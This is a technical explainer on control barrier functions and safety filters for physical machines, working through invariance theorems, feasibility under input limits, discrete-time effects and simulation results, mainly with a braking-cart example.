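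Let C be the set of states with φ ≤ 0, where φ is continuously differentiable. Ames and colleagues prove that C is forward invariant under three premises:

- At every state in a region D containing C, some admissible control satisfies φ̇ ≤ −α(φ). ("When input limits leave no safe control" deals with this premise.)
- The gradient of φ is nonzero wherever φ = 0.
- The controller satisfies the inequality throughout D and is Lipschitz continuous. This means that, near any state, the control changes by at most a constant times the change in the state.

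The theorem adds that states in D but outside C approach C over time.

For the linear rule φ̇ ≤ −λφ, the proof takes one line. The derivative of φe^(λt) is (φ̇ + λφ)e^(λt), which is never positive, so

φ(t) ≤ φ(0)e^(−λt).

If φ starts at or below zero, the right-hand side never becomes positive. If φ starts above zero, the bound shrinks towards zero.

For a general α, the proof compares φ with a number y that starts at the same value and obeys ẏ = −α(y). Since y falls whenever it is positive, it cannot rise above zero from below. And φ cannot exceed y, because φ rises no faster than y whenever the two are equal.

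The last step needs further argument because two curves with equal slopes might still separate. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) proves the step with a sequence of comparison curves that start slightly higher than y and rise slightly faster. φ cannot cross any of them, and they converge to a solution of the original equation.

### The theorem for the safe set algorithm

Chen and colleagues prove invariance for the linear safety index. They assume that φ0 is smooth enough, that the constants aᵢ are positive, and that at every state with φ ≥ 0 some admissible control makes φ fall faster than η.

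Suppose φ starts at or below zero but is positive at a later time t. Let t′ be the last time before t at which φ is zero. From t′ to t, φ is at or above zero, so the algorithm makes it fall. It must then be below zero at t, which contradicts the assumption that it is positive.

This shows that φ stays at or below zero, but the specification concerns φ0. The partial products defined earlier satisfy φⱼ = φⱼ₋₁ + aⱼφ̇ⱼ₋₁. If φⱼ ≤ 0, then

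φ̇ⱼ₋₁ ≤ −φⱼ₋₁/aⱼ,

which is the linear barrier rule with gain 1/aⱼ. Each function therefore keeps the one below it at or under zero, down to φ0. The safe set algorithm needs its own rule only for the last function in the chain and gets the barrier rule for all the others.

If φ starts above zero, it reaches zero within φ(0)/η seconds. Chen and colleagues also claim that the state then enters the whole invariant set, including φ0 ≤ 0, in finite time, but their proof shows only that the lower functions decrease while positive. Each function's guaranteed rate of decrease is proportional to its value, so it can decay exponentially without ever reaching zero.

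The cart gives a counterexample to finite-time return for φ0. Let k = 0.5 s as before, so that φ = −p − 0.5v, and replace the wall with a painted line. The cart starts 10 cm past the line, moving back toward it at 0.3 m/s, with nominal control u0 = −3v. Then p = −0.1e^(−3t) and φ = −0.05e^(−3t). Because φ is always negative, the filter never acts, and the cart approaches the line but never reaches it. The finite-time guarantee therefore holds for φ, but for φ0 the theorem guarantees only an exponential return.

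### When the gradient vanishes

Suppose the state is a single number x with ẋ = −1, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. Starting from x = 1, the state leaves the set after one second. Konda and colleagues use this system to show how a badly chosen φ can hide the fact that the set is not invariant.

Let φ = −x³. This function is at most zero exactly when x ≥ 0, and

φ̇ = −3x²ẋ = 3x² = 3|φ|^(2/3).

Let α(s) = −3|s|^(2/3) for s ≤ 0 and 3s^(2/3) for s > 0. (In the literature, which uses h = x³, this appears as α(r) = 3r^(2/3) on the safe side.) This α is strictly increasing and zero at zero. At every state in the set, φ̇ = −α(φ), so the barrier rule holds throughout the set, but the state still leaves it.

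The gradient of φ is −3x², which is zero at the boundary, so φ̇ is zero there no matter how fast x moves. Nagumo's condition therefore holds without constraining the motion. Ames and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper on the modern barrier rule did not state the gradient premise, although its proof depended on it.

Requiring the inequality on a neighbourhood of the set, not just on the set, repairs the argument. Just outside the set, φ is positive, so the barrier rule requires φ̇ < 0. In the example, φ̇ = 3x² is positive there, so no strictly increasing α with α(0) = 0 works, and φ = −x³ correctly fails the test. If a function passes the test, the argument for the safe set algorithm, which does not use the gradient, applies to it too. The value of φ cannot rise from zero to a positive value through states where it is falling.

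Konda and colleagues also work out how fast φ may rise outside the set while the set remains invariant. Suppose that φ̇ ≤ ρ(φ) for small positive φ, where ρ is continuous, ρ(0) = 0 and ρ(s) > 0 for s > 0. The integral of 1/ρ(s) from 0 to ε is the shortest time in which φ can rise from 0 to ε. If this time is infinite, φ cannot rise above zero. The integral is infinite for ρ(s) = Ls with any positive constant L, but for ρ(s) = 3s^(2/3) it equals ε^(1/3), which is finite.

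A set can therefore be invariant even if it repels the states outside it. With ẋ = x and φ = −x, a state that starts at x ≥ 0 stays there, while a state that starts below zero moves further away. The barrier rule on a neighbourhood rules out such a system because, besides invariance, it requires states outside the set to return to it.

The gradient problem does not arise for the cart, because the gradient of φ = −p − 0.5v is (−1, −0.5) everywhere. Checking the linear rule would also have revealed the faulty φ, because 3x² ≤ λx³ is false for positive x below 3/λ.

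### When one state has several futures

Consider ẋ = −√|x| with the safe set x ≥ 0 and φ = −x. The gradient of φ is −1, and φ̇ = 0 at the boundary, so Nagumo's condition holds. From x = 0, the state can stay at zero forever. But x = −t²/4 also satisfies the equation, because its derivative is −t/2 = −√|x|, and this solution leaves the set at once.

Konda and colleagues call a set weakly invariant if at least one solution from each of its states stays inside. Weak invariance does not guarantee safety, because when several solutions start from the same state, the equation does not determine which one the machine will follow. Lipschitz continuity removes this problem by making the solution unique. The function √|x| is not Lipschitz continuous because its slope becomes infinite at zero.

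The barrier rule on a neighbourhood also excludes this system, because φ̇ = √φ is positive outside the set, where the rule requires it to be negative. If the inequality holds on a neighbourhood and the closed-loop system is continuous, every solution that starts in the set stays there, even if several solutions start from the same state.

### How a projection can lose Lipschitz continuity

A safety filter computes its control by projection, so its designer cannot assume that the control is Lipschitz continuous. With one safety constraint and no input limits, the closed form divides by ‖Lgφ‖². Xu and colleagues prove that the smallest control satisfying the barrier rule is locally Lipschitz if the functions in the problem are and Lgφ is never zero. The filter's control is also locally Lipschitz if Lgφ vanishes only at states where Lfφ is strictly below the bound, because the filter does not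 change the nominal control near those states.

Several constraints can cause trouble even when each one is smooth and a solution always exists. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, discuss a counterexample by the optimisation theorist Stephen Robinson. It has two state variables and four inputs, and it minimises ‖u‖² subject to

u3 − u2 ≥ 1,
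u3 + u2 ≥ 1,
u3 − u1 ≥ 1,
u3 + u1 + x1u4 ≥ 1 + x2.

For small positive s, the solution is (0, 0, 1, 0) at the state (s, 0) and (0, 0, 1, s/2) at the state (s, s²/2). The two states are s²/2 apart and the controls are s/2 apart, so the control changes 1/s times as much as the state. This factor is 100 when s = 0.01, and it grows without bound as s approaches zero.

The term x1u4 causes this. When x1 = 0, the term disappears and the four constraints are no longer independent, since the left-hand sides of the first two add up to 2u3, and so do those of the last two. When x1 is nonzero, the constraints are independent again, and the filter can use u4 to satisfy the last one.

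Robinson's control is still continuous, so the closed-loop system has at least one solution, but it may have more than one. Mestres and colleagues also prove that this failure cannot occur with a single input if the constraints are smooth and some control satisfies all of them strictly. The cart under the barrier rule meets these conditions wherever the rule requires less than 5 m/s² of braking. Without a strictly feasible control, a projected control can jump or even become unbounded.

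*Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) proposes replacing the quadratic program with a second-order cone program that guarantees a locally Lipschitz control. A second-order cone program is a convex problem whose constraints can limit the length of a vector.

### Rules that switch at φ = 0

The safe set algorithm and the sublevel rule make the control discontinuous at φ = 0, so the Lipschitz premise fails by design. At 2 m/s with u0 = 0 and η = 0.5 m/s, the safe set algorithm commands no braking just inside the set and 5 m/s² of braking on the boundary.

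Taken literally, the resulting differential equation has no solution from this point. The cart cannot stay on φ = 0, because the rule gives φ̇ = −0.5 there. It cannot move inside either, because φ rises at 2 m/s at every nearby state inside the set.

The mathematician Aleksei Filippov defined solutions for such systems in which the velocity at a jump may be any weighted average of the velocities at nearby states. On the edge, the cart can combine φ̇ = −0.5 with a weight of 0.8 and φ̇ = 2 with a weight of 0.2, which gives φ̇ = 0. The average braking is then 0.8 × 5 = 4 m/s², as in the rapid switching described earlier. At 0.5 m/s, the filter alternates between 2 m/s² and no braking, with equal weights.

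The set is still invariant under the changed definition, because the rule makes φ fall at every state with φ > 0, so no solution can leave the set. The values of the control exactly on φ = 0 do not affect Filippov's averages, because that surface has zero volume. A filter that acted only on the surface would therefore not guarantee invariance.

The sublevel rule causes less trouble when φ is known exactly. The cart stays on the edge after the first correction, so its motion satisfies the differential equation at every instant except the moment of arrival. The motion is therefore a Carathéodory solution, another standard generalisation of a classical solution.

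For a robot that controls its velocity directly, the sublevel rule produces a projected dynamical system. The state moves freely inside the set, and at the boundary the rule removes the outward part of the velocity. Mestres and colleagues cite results showing that, for convex sets, such systems can have unique solutions that stay in the set, even though the velocity is discontinuous at the boundary.

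On a real machine, the safe set algorithm switches rapidly, or chatters, even with perfect measurements. The sublevel rule chatters if sensor noise makes the measured φ change sign repeatedly. At 2 m/s, its command then alternates between zero and about 4 m/s².

Konda and colleagues give this sensitivity as a reason to constrain the control at every state instead of only at the boundary. Under the barrier rule, the required braking at 2 m/s rises continuously from zero to 4 m/s². This increase is spread over φ from −1 to 0 when λ = 2 per second, but only over the last 0.02 when λ = 100. With a very large λ, the rule is still Lipschitz, but in practice it behaves much like a switch.

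### Disturbances and actuator errors

The theorems apply to the machine only if the model of it is exact. Besides the earlier result on persistent disturbances, Xu and colleagues show that the original set stays invariant under the barrier rule if the disturbance is small enough and shrinks to zero as the state approaches the set from outside.

Input-to-state safety extends such results to disturbances of any size. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, define it as a bound on how far the state can leave the set, where the bound increases with the largest disturbance so far. One sufficient condition is

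φ̇ ≤ −α(φ) + ρ(|w|),

where w is the disturbance and ρ is increasing, unbounded and zero at zero. For the cart with λ = 2, this gives φ ≤ 0.25|w|, the general form of the limits calculated earlier for a sloping track.

In other systems, ‖Lgφ‖ can be arbitrarily large, and so can the effect of an actuator error on φ̇. The usual remedy is to make the rule stricter where ‖Lgφ‖ is large. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) compares three terms that a designer can subtract from the bound −α(φ). In the table, y stands for ‖Lgφ‖, and γ1 and γ2 are positive constants.

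| Subtracted term | Actuator error up to γ1 | Larger actuator error |
|---|---|---|
| γ2y² (input-to-state safe rule) | enlarged set invariant | larger enlarged set invariant |
| γ1y | original set invariant | no guarantee |
| γ1y + γ2y² (robust rule) | original set invariant | enlarged set invariant |

An error of size d adds at most yd to φ̇. The term γ1y cancels this completely if d ≤ γ1. The term γ2y² leaves at most d²/(4γ2), because yd − γ2y² is largest at y = d/(2γ2). The combined term cancels errors up to γ1 and limits the effect of larger ones, and a designer can choose it without knowing how large the errors will be.

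For the cart, y is always 0.5. With γ1 = 0.4 and γ2 = 1, the subtracted term is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, so the filter brakes by an extra 0.9 m/s². If something then pushes the cart towards the wall at 1.2 m/s², φ can settle no higher than 0.075, compared with 0.3 under the plain rule. The extra braking is nearly a fifth of the brakes' maximum, and the guarantee holds only while the brakes can supply it.

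### Errors in the measured state

When the state estimate is wrong, the filter computes the control for the wrong state. Nanayakkara and colleagues treat the difference between this control and the correct one as an actuator error. If the controller is Lipschitz, a small estimation error produces a small control error, so the robust rule covers both estimation and actuator errors.

If the cart overestimates its distance from the wall by 2 cm, it brakes 0.08 m/s² too weakly with λ = 2 and 4 m/s² too weakly with λ = 100. When the error is constant, both filters end up enforcing a boundary 2 cm too close to the wall. If the error fluctuates, the filter with λ = 100 makes the braking jump by up to 4 m/s².

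An older approach, the measurement-robust barrier function, keeps the original set invariant as long as the estimation error stays within a known bound. Nanayakkara and colleagues object that such a function may not exist even where an ordinary barrier function does, and that it does not guarantee that a state outside the set will return to it. When the inputs have no limits, every function that meets Nanayakkara and colleagues' strict form of the barrier condition also works for their robust rule.

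The argument for invariance does not hold if the model omits a physical constraint. Zhang, Kazma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems*, simulated a wind turbine whose variables must satisfy an algebraic equation at every instant. They tested a standard filter that left out this equation, so it was designed as if the control could be chosen more freely than the turbine allowed. The simulation started inside the safe set, at φ = −0.130, but the filter's quadratic program later became infeasible and φ rose to 0.106.

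### Filters that act in steps

A digital filter measures the state, computes a control and holds it for a time Δt. In the simplest case, the control sets φ̇ directly, as when a robot controls its own velocity and φ = −p. If the nominal control uses the whole allowance of the linear barrier rule, then

φ(next) = φ − λΔt·φ = (1 − λΔt)φ.

When φ is negative, its next value is at most zero only if λΔt ≤ 1. At 100 updates per second, this limits λ to 100. With λ = 150, the factor 1 − λΔt is −0.5, so a robot at φ = −0.1 ends the step at φ = +0.05.

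For the real cart, even λΔt = 1 is not quite enough, because φ̇ changes during the step. Suppose Δt = 0.1 s, λ = 10, and the cart is 0.85 m from the wall, approaching at 1 m/s with u0 = −5 m/s². Then φ = −0.35 and φ̇ = 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, the most the rule allows. But the cart speeds up during the step, and φ ends at +0.025.

With the safe set algorithm, φ can overshoot zero by as much as it rises in one time step. If φ is just below zero when the filter checks it, the filter does nothing until the next update. At 2 m/s with Δt = 0.01 s, φ rises during that step by 0.02 if u0 = 0 and by about 0.045 if u0 = −5 m/s².

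Zhao and colleagues avoid this by constraining the next state instead of the rate of change:

φ(next) ≤ max(φ − η, 0),

where η is now an amount per step. If φ ≤ 0 at one update, it is also at most zero at the next, so invariance at the update times follows by induction. If φ starts above zero and η stays constant, φ reaches zero after at most φ/η steps, rounded up. The filter needs a way to predict the next state, but a simulator is enough.

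This version intervenes slightly before the boundary. With φ = −0.001 in the 2 m/s example and Δt = 0.01 s, it brakes at about 3.8 m/s² so that φ is zero at the end of the step. When φ is negative, the condition φ(next) ≤ 0 is approximately φ̇ ≤ −φ/Δt, which is the barrier rule with λ = 1/Δt. Inside the set, a safe set algorithm that takes the next step into account therefore behaves like a barrier rule with the largest gain that works in the simplest case.

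The rule controls φ, but the distance itself could still fall below its minimum during a step. The margin σ in the index of Zhao and colleagues prevents this. With the exponent n = 1, the index is

φ = σ + d_min − d − kḋ,

and σ must be larger than the greatest distance the robot can lose in one step. With φ ≤ 0, a robot that is approaching the obstacle then has more than σ to spare. At a top speed of 2 m/s, σ must exceed 2 cm for steps of 0.01 s and 20 cm for steps of 0.1 s.

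The cart doesn't need this margin if its steps are shorter than k = 0.5 s. When it approaches the wall with φ ≤ 0, it is at least 0.5|v| away. If it brakes to a stop and reverses within the step, it moves less than |v|Δt closer, so it doesn't reach the wall. If it is still approaching at the end of the step, φ(next) ≤ 0 means it is still in front of the wall.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that their mobile robots return to the safe set in finite time, but this requires an extra procedure. They make η proportional to |cos α|, where α is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the obstacle. When a robot circles the obstacle, cos α = 0 and η is zero, so the robot could circle forever outside the safe set. The extra procedure detects when |cos α| is small and makes the robot speed up or turn.

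### From an invariant set back to a barrier function

Ames and colleagues state a converse to the barrier theorem. If C is compact (closed and bounded), the gradient of φ is nonzero on the boundary of C, and some control law keeps C invariant, then φ is a control barrier function on C.

To see why, fix the control law and let M(c) be the largest value of φ̇ among the states in C where φ = c. M(c) is finite because C is compact. Nagumo's condition gives M(0) ≤ 0, so by continuity any positive values of M(c) must shrink to zero as c rises to zero. There is therefore a strictly increasing α with α(0) = 0 and −α(c) ≥ M(c) for every c ≤ 0. This gives φ̇ ≤ −α(φ) throughout C, which is the barrier rule.

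Without compactness, M(c) can be infinite. For example, in the system ẋ = −xz, ż = 0, the set x ≥ 0 is invariant because x(t) = x(0)e^(−zt) never changes sign. But with φ = −x, at any fixed φ < 0, φ̇ = xz grows without bound as z increases, so no α(φ) bounds it.

The original barrier condition of 2007 has no such converse, because it does not allow φ to rise anywhere. Lyu and colleagues show this with the system ẋ = −x and the safe set x ≥ 0. The state approaches zero from above without crossing it, so the system is safe, but any suitable φ must rise as the state nears the boundary. The function φ = −x satisfies the modern rule, since φ̇ = x = −φ. Lyu and colleagues also prove the converse for input-to-state safety, so every system with this property has a barrier function that certifies it.

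A designer cannot use these converses to determine which sets are invariant. The theorem of Ames and colleagues assumes a set that some control law already keeps invariant, so it does not help a designer who has only a specification such as p ≥ 0 find a smaller invariant set within it. The theorem also does not guarantee a moderate α, so the resulting filter may still intervene late and hard. It covers only states in C, so it does not guarantee that the machine returns to C after a disturbance.

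A set can be control invariant even if the safe set algorithm has no solution at some points on its boundary, because invariance requires only φ̇ ≤ 0 there, while the algorithm requires φ̇ ≤ −η. For example, the cart's viability kernel is control invariant, but on its curved edge even full braking only gives φ̇ = 0, so the algorithm has no solution there for any positive η.

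## When input limits leave no safe control

The invariance theorems assume that at every relevant state, some control within the input limits U satisfies the safety constraint. This assumption can fail when actuators are limited. For example, the cart's brakes deliver at most 5 m/s², and if a designer chooses φ without accounting for this limit, the resulting filter may require stronger braking.

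### The test at a single state

A constraint φ̇ ≤ ξ has a solution exactly when the smallest φ̇ that the actuators can produce is at most ξ:

min (Lfφ + Lgφ·u) ≤ ξ, with the minimum over all u in U.

If each input has its own limits, lᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ hᵢ, the minimum splits into one small problem per input. An input that raises φ̇ goes to its lower limit, and an input that reduces φ̇ goes to its upper limit. The test becomes

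Lfφ + Σᵢ min((Lgφ)ᵢlᵢ, (Lgφ)ᵢhᵢ) ≤ ξ,

which Autenrieb and colleagues prove to be necessary and sufficient. In the earlier two-input example, Lfφ = 2, Lgφ = (3, 4) and each input lies between −0.9 and 0.9. The smallest possible φ̇ is 2 − 0.9 × 7 = −4.3, so a bound of −1 has a solution and a bound of −5 does not. The nominal control does not appear in the test. It influences which permitted control the filter chooses, but not whether there is one.

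Actuators often have rate limits too. Autenrieb and colleagues handle these by solving for the change in each input since the last time step. This change is limited by the actuator's range or its speed, whichever is tighter. Suppose the cart's brakes can change by at most 20 m/s² per second and the filter runs every 0.01 s. From zero braking, the cart can reach at most 0.2 m/s² in the next step and needs a quarter of a second to reach full braking, so the safe set algorithm's jump from 0 to 5 m/s² at the boundary is impossible. In the earlier example at 2 m/s, the barrier rule's braking grew by at most 8 m/s² per second, which these brakes can follow.

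If the test succeeds and u0 is within the limits, the exact projection can be found by repeating a short procedure. Each pass computes the correction as if the remaining inputs had no limits, then fixes any input that exceeds its limit at that limit. The next pass spreads the remaining correction over the other inputs, and the procedure stops when none exceeds its limit. In the example with ξ = −1 and u0 = (0.9, 0), the first pass gives (0.216, −0.912). The second input exceeds its limit, so it is fixed at −0.9, and the second pass gives (0.2, −0.9). An input fixed at its limit never has to be changed again, so n inputs take at most n passes. On the random problems with 32 inputs, 11 passes were enough.

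The random problems also included 640 with no solution. The related method described earlier, which searches for a single multiplier m, identified all of them. When the computer cannot confirm that its answer satisfies the constraint, Autenrieb and colleagues suggest trying the control that gives the smallest possible φ̇, with every input at one of its limits. For the cart, this is full braking.

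### Inputs without limits

A larger U can only lower the smallest achievable φ̇, so stronger actuators can only add feasible states, as *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) points out. If the inputs have no limits, a single constraint can fail only where Lgφ = 0, because anywhere else a large enough control makes φ̇ as negative as necessary. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026) therefore reduces the barrier condition for unlimited inputs to a check at the states where Lgφ = 0.

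The cart's index −p − kv has Lgφ = −k everywhere, so without input limits the filter would always have a solution, even if the solution was to brake at 50 m/s².

Other functions can fail even with unlimited inputs. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies ellipsoidal forbidden regions. In one example, a double integrator with position q and velocity v must stay out of the ellipse q² − qv + v² < 1. With φ = 1 − q² + qv − v², the control has no effect on φ̇ where v = q/2. There φ̇ = −0.75q², so φ falls whatever the control does, and the barrier rule still holds.

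For the mirror-image ellipse, q² + qv + v² < 1, the control has no effect where v = −q/2, and there φ̇ = +0.75q². At the boundary point q = 1.15, v = −0.58, φ rises at a rate of 1 whatever the control does. Changing the gain λ can't help, because the barrier rule requires φ̇ ≤ 0 on the boundary for every λ. Mousavi and colleagues prove that, for a single ellipsoidal region and a linear system with unlimited inputs, if the linear barrier rule is feasible throughout the safe set for one positive gain, it is feasible for every positive gain.

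### The cart at 5 m/s

Now let the cart coast towards the wall at V = 5 m/s with u0 = 0, under a barrier chain with two equal gains a. This is the same as the index −p − kv with k = 1/a and the barrier rule with λ = a. The filter requires

u ≥ 2a|v| − a²p.

Braking starts when the cart is 2V/a from the wall. The deceleration t seconds later is a²Vte^(−at), which peaks at aV/e when t = 1/a.

| Gain a (per second) | Braking starts at | Peak demand |
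|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 2 | 5 m | 3.7 m/s² |
| 3 | 3.3 m | 5.5 m/s² |
| 4 | 2.5 m | 7.4 m/s² |
| 5 | 2 m | 9.2 m/s² |

The brakes can meet the demand only if a is at most about 2.7. The formula also holds when the nominal control accelerates the cart towards the wall, provided V is the highest speed the cart reaches. With a gain of 5, the filter first intervenes 2 m from the wall, but the cart needs 2.5 m to stop.

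With a gain of 3, the required braking exceeds 5 m/s² about 0.2 s after braking starts. The cart is then 2.35 m from the wall, moving at 4.4 m/s, and needs 1.9 m to stop. If the software brakes fully whenever the constraint has no solution, the constraint becomes feasible again after 0.4 s and the cart never reaches the wall. If the software applies the nominal control instead, the cart hits the wall at 4.4 m/s.

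With k = 0.5 s and η = 0.5 m/s, the safe set algorithm does not intervene until φ = 0, which occurs 2.5 m from the wall when the cart is moving at 5 m/s. It then requires 5 − 0.5u ≤ −0.5, or u ≥ 11 m/s², more than twice what the brakes can deliver. However, full braking from this state would stop the cart just as it touches the wall.

The barrier chain with a = 2 uses the same φ and never requires more than 3.7 m/s² on this approach, because it starts braking at 5 m. But φ is still not safe to use at every state in its set. If the cart starts 2.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s, the barrier rule immediately requires 10 m/s².

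### Infeasible constraints and unavoidable collisions

These examples show that a collision can be avoidable even when the safety constraint has no solution. The constraint can also have a solution when a collision is unavoidable. With a gain of 10, a cart 1 m from the wall at 5 m/s has to satisfy u ≥ 100 − 100 = 0. Coasting meets this constraint, so the filter does not intervene, although no control can prevent the crash.

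Lin and colleagues distinguish two causes of infeasibility. In intrinsic infeasibility, the set φ ≤ 0 is not control invariant, so no other φ or α for the same set can be valid. In representational infeasibility, the set is control invariant, but at some state inside it, no allowed input satisfies the condition imposed by the particular φ and α.

Their example of representational infeasibility has a single state variable, with ẋ = x(1 − x²) + xu and |u| ≤ ¼ when their scale parameter is 1. The safe set is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and φ = x² − 1. The drift pushes the state outwards but fades to zero at the edge, where even a weak control can hold the state. When |x| is between about 0.42 and 0.83, the drift is too strong for any allowed control to satisfy the linear barrier rule with λ = ¼, although the state can pass through this range without leaving the safe set. Doubling λ to ½ makes the rule feasible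 everywhere.

A larger gain helps here, but Kim warns that a steep α makes the constraint harder to satisfy. Both are true because raising a gain has more than one effect. At a fixed state inside a fixed set, a larger λ always loosens the barrier rule. But it also lets the machine approach the edge faster, and it may then need a harder correction there. In the cart's chain with equal gains, a larger a also reduces k = 1/a, which adds to the set states from which the brakes can't stop the cart.

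Lin and colleagues illustrate intrinsic infeasibility with a vehicle that enters a corridor too fast for its brakes. They raised the gain from 4 to 8 when the constraint first became infeasible. This made it feasible again for a while, but the vehicle still left the corridor, as it did even under maximum braking from the start. They recommend checking whether the set is control invariant before adjusting φ or α, though they admit this check can be as hard as verifying a barrier function.

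### The viability kernel as the safe set

*Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) defines the viability kernel as the largest control invariant subset of the specification set. Using this kernel avoids intrinsic infeasibility. For the cart, one can use the earlier stopping-distance function φ = v²/10 − p when the cart is approaching the wall and φ = −p otherwise.

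While the cart is approaching, full braking keeps this φ constant. The barrier rule allows φ̇ up to −α(φ), which is zero on the edge of the kernel and positive inside it. Full braking therefore satisfies the rule for every α at every state in the kernel where the cart is approaching. When the cart is stationary or moving away, φ̇ = −v ≤ 0 and the rule holds without braking.

The safe set algorithm, by contrast, has no solution on the kernel's curved edge for any positive η, as the previous section noted. The same problem affects other machines. Suppose φ is smooth with a nonzero gradient at a state on the edge of a machine's viability kernel and strictly inside the specification set. If some control could make φ̇ negative there, it would also carry nearby states just outside the kernel back into it without violating the specification on the way. The machine could then stay safe forever from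 those states, so they would belong to the kernel, which contradicts their being outside it. The lowest achievable φ̇ at such a state is therefore zero.

The barrier rule can thus protect the whole kernel if a suitable φ and α exist, while the safe set algorithm with a fixed η can protect only part of it. With the linear index, the algorithm is feasible on the edge φ = 0 when |v| ≤ 5k − η. To cover speeds up to 5 m/s with η = 0.5 m/s, k must be at least 1.1 s, which keeps the cart 5.5 m from the wall at top speed. With the same linear index, the barrier rule needs k = 1 s, which keeps the cart 5 m away. With the kernel's φ, the distance falls to 2.5 m. Of the 3 m difference between the algorithm and the kernel, 2.5 m comes from the straight edge of the linear index and 0.5 m from η.

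η excludes the part of the kernel where the cart has no spare braking capacity. On the kernel's edge, a cart whose brakes deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of 5 will hit the wall. Just outside the kernel, the barrier rule also has no solution, because it requires φ to fall and the cart can at best hold φ constant. By excluding these states, the safe set algorithm keeps the margin against disturbances described earlier.

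Some versions of the safe set algorithm avoid the conflict. *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2022) requires only that some control within the limits gives φ̇ ≤ 0 wherever φ = 0. The discrete-time version by Zhao and colleagues requires φ ≤ 0 at the next step if the current state is in the set. Full braking meets this requirement on the edge of the cart's kernel.

### Candidate and valid energy functions

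Kim argues that many published safety guarantees are circular. In the simplest case, one assumes that some controller always keeps the system in the set C, then concludes that C is forward invariant under that controller, which is true but only restates the assumption. Kim sees the same circularity in papers that assume their φ is a control barrier function and then cite the invariance theorem.

The theorem is correct. Ames and colleagues include the input set U in their definition of a control barrier function, so the definition requires a permitted control at every state. Anyone who applies the theorem must show that their φ meets this condition. Kim therefore distinguishes a candidate function from a valid one. A candidate is any smooth φ whose set φ ≤ 0 lies inside the specification set. It becomes valid once someone has shown that, under the machine's real input limits, a permitted control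 exists at every state for which safety is claimed.

For the cart, the candidate φ = −p − 0.5v, together with p ≥ 0, is easy to write down. With the barrier rule, it is valid for approach speeds up to 2.5 m/s, but not for 5 m/s. A single state where the constraint applies but has no solution is enough to invalidate it, and Chen and colleagues likewise call a safety index invalid in that case.

Some papers use "valid" less strictly. *Safe Adaptation with Multiplicative Uncertainties Using Robust Safe Set Algorithm* (2019) requires that the control can influence φ̇ and that the states reachable under φ meet the specification. The first condition guarantees a solution if the inputs have no limits, which is the case the paper considers. The cart's index meets this condition everywhere because Lgφ is always −0.5, even at the state where the safe set algorithm requires 11 m/s². *Braking within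 Barriers* (2025), which deals with vehicles with limited inputs, warns that an arbitrary φ may not be valid and that a valid one is hard to find.

Adding safety as a hard constraint to an optimisation problem does not guarantee a safe control either. The problem may have a solution now but none half a second later, in which case the controller is undefined and the proof no longer applies. Control engineers call the existence of a solution at all future times recursive feasibility. Kim recommends that authors state the set and the range of states for which they claim safety, call an unverified function a candidate, and check the constraint under the real input limits.

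### Machines that are safe when they do nothing

Kim calls a system passively safe with respect to a set C if C is forward invariant when the control is zero. Such a system meets the feasibility condition if zero is an allowed control, because it can then stay in C by applying no control.

The main examples are driftless systems, in which f(x) = 0, so the state stops changing when the control is zero. A robot that controls its velocity directly is driftless, as is a robot arm in a model where the controller sets joint velocities. Zero control gives φ̇ = 0, which satisfies the barrier rule at every safe state. Zero control also satisfies the barrier constraints for any number of fixed obstacles at once. The cart is not driftless because it keeps moving at zero acceleration.

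Kim describes a common mismatch between theory and experiment. A paper states its theorem for a general system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, defines a candidate energy function from the squared distance to an obstacle, and uses that function in a quadratic program. The experiment then tests the resulting filter on a robot whose control input is its velocity. The test succeeds, but it is little evidence that the filter would work on machines with inertia, where the same candidate would fail.

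Moving obstacles can make even a driftless robot unsafe. Their motion adds a term to φ̇, called virtual drift by Kim, that the robot does not control. For example, if a person walks towards a robot at 1.5 m/s and the robot can back away at only 1 m/s, the distance between them shrinks by at least 0.5 m every second, whatever the filter does.

Kim also tested a driftless robot in simulated crowds, with 500 runs per setting. Among 20 moving obstacles, a learned policy collided in 19.4% of runs. Adding a barrier-function term to the training reward reduced this to 15.6%, adding a safety filter to the original policy reduced it to 10.8%, and using both reduced it to 9.8%. The filter clearly improved on the original policy, but the difference between the last two figures could easily be chance. Kim lists incompatible constraints from several obstacles, limited inputs and the discrete time steps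 as possible reasons why the filter still failed in about one run in ten.

### Kim's trials with inertia

In a separate experiment, Kim compared machines with and without drift in a simulated 10 m × 10 m workspace with ten fixed round obstacles. Each setting had 100 trials with random starts and goals, and the filter ran every 0.01 s. The velocity-controlled robot and a velocity-controlled three-joint arm had no collisions and no infeasible programs at any gain from 1 to 5. The same was true when Kim replaced the barrier rule with a naive constraint that only required the next predicted state to be collision-free.

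The third machine was a double integrator with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², the same as the cart's. It used the barrier chain with two equal gains. With both gains at 1 or both at 2, it had no collisions and no infeasible programs at any speed limit from 1 to 5 m/s. For higher gains, the table gives the collision and infeasibility rates in percent at each speed limit. The naive constraint in the last row used a two-step lookahead.

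| Gain | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 33 / 4 | 32 / 6 | 30 / 5 |
| 4 | 17 / 0 | 68 / 1 | 68 / 4 | 63 / 5 | 60 / 8 |
| 5 | 50 / 1 | 80 / 1 | 82 / 2 | 77 / 2 | 74 / 7 |
| Naive constraint | 87 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 88 / 0 |

The naive constraint failed because it took effect too late. At 5 m/s, the robot travels 10 cm in two time steps but needs 2.5 m to stop.

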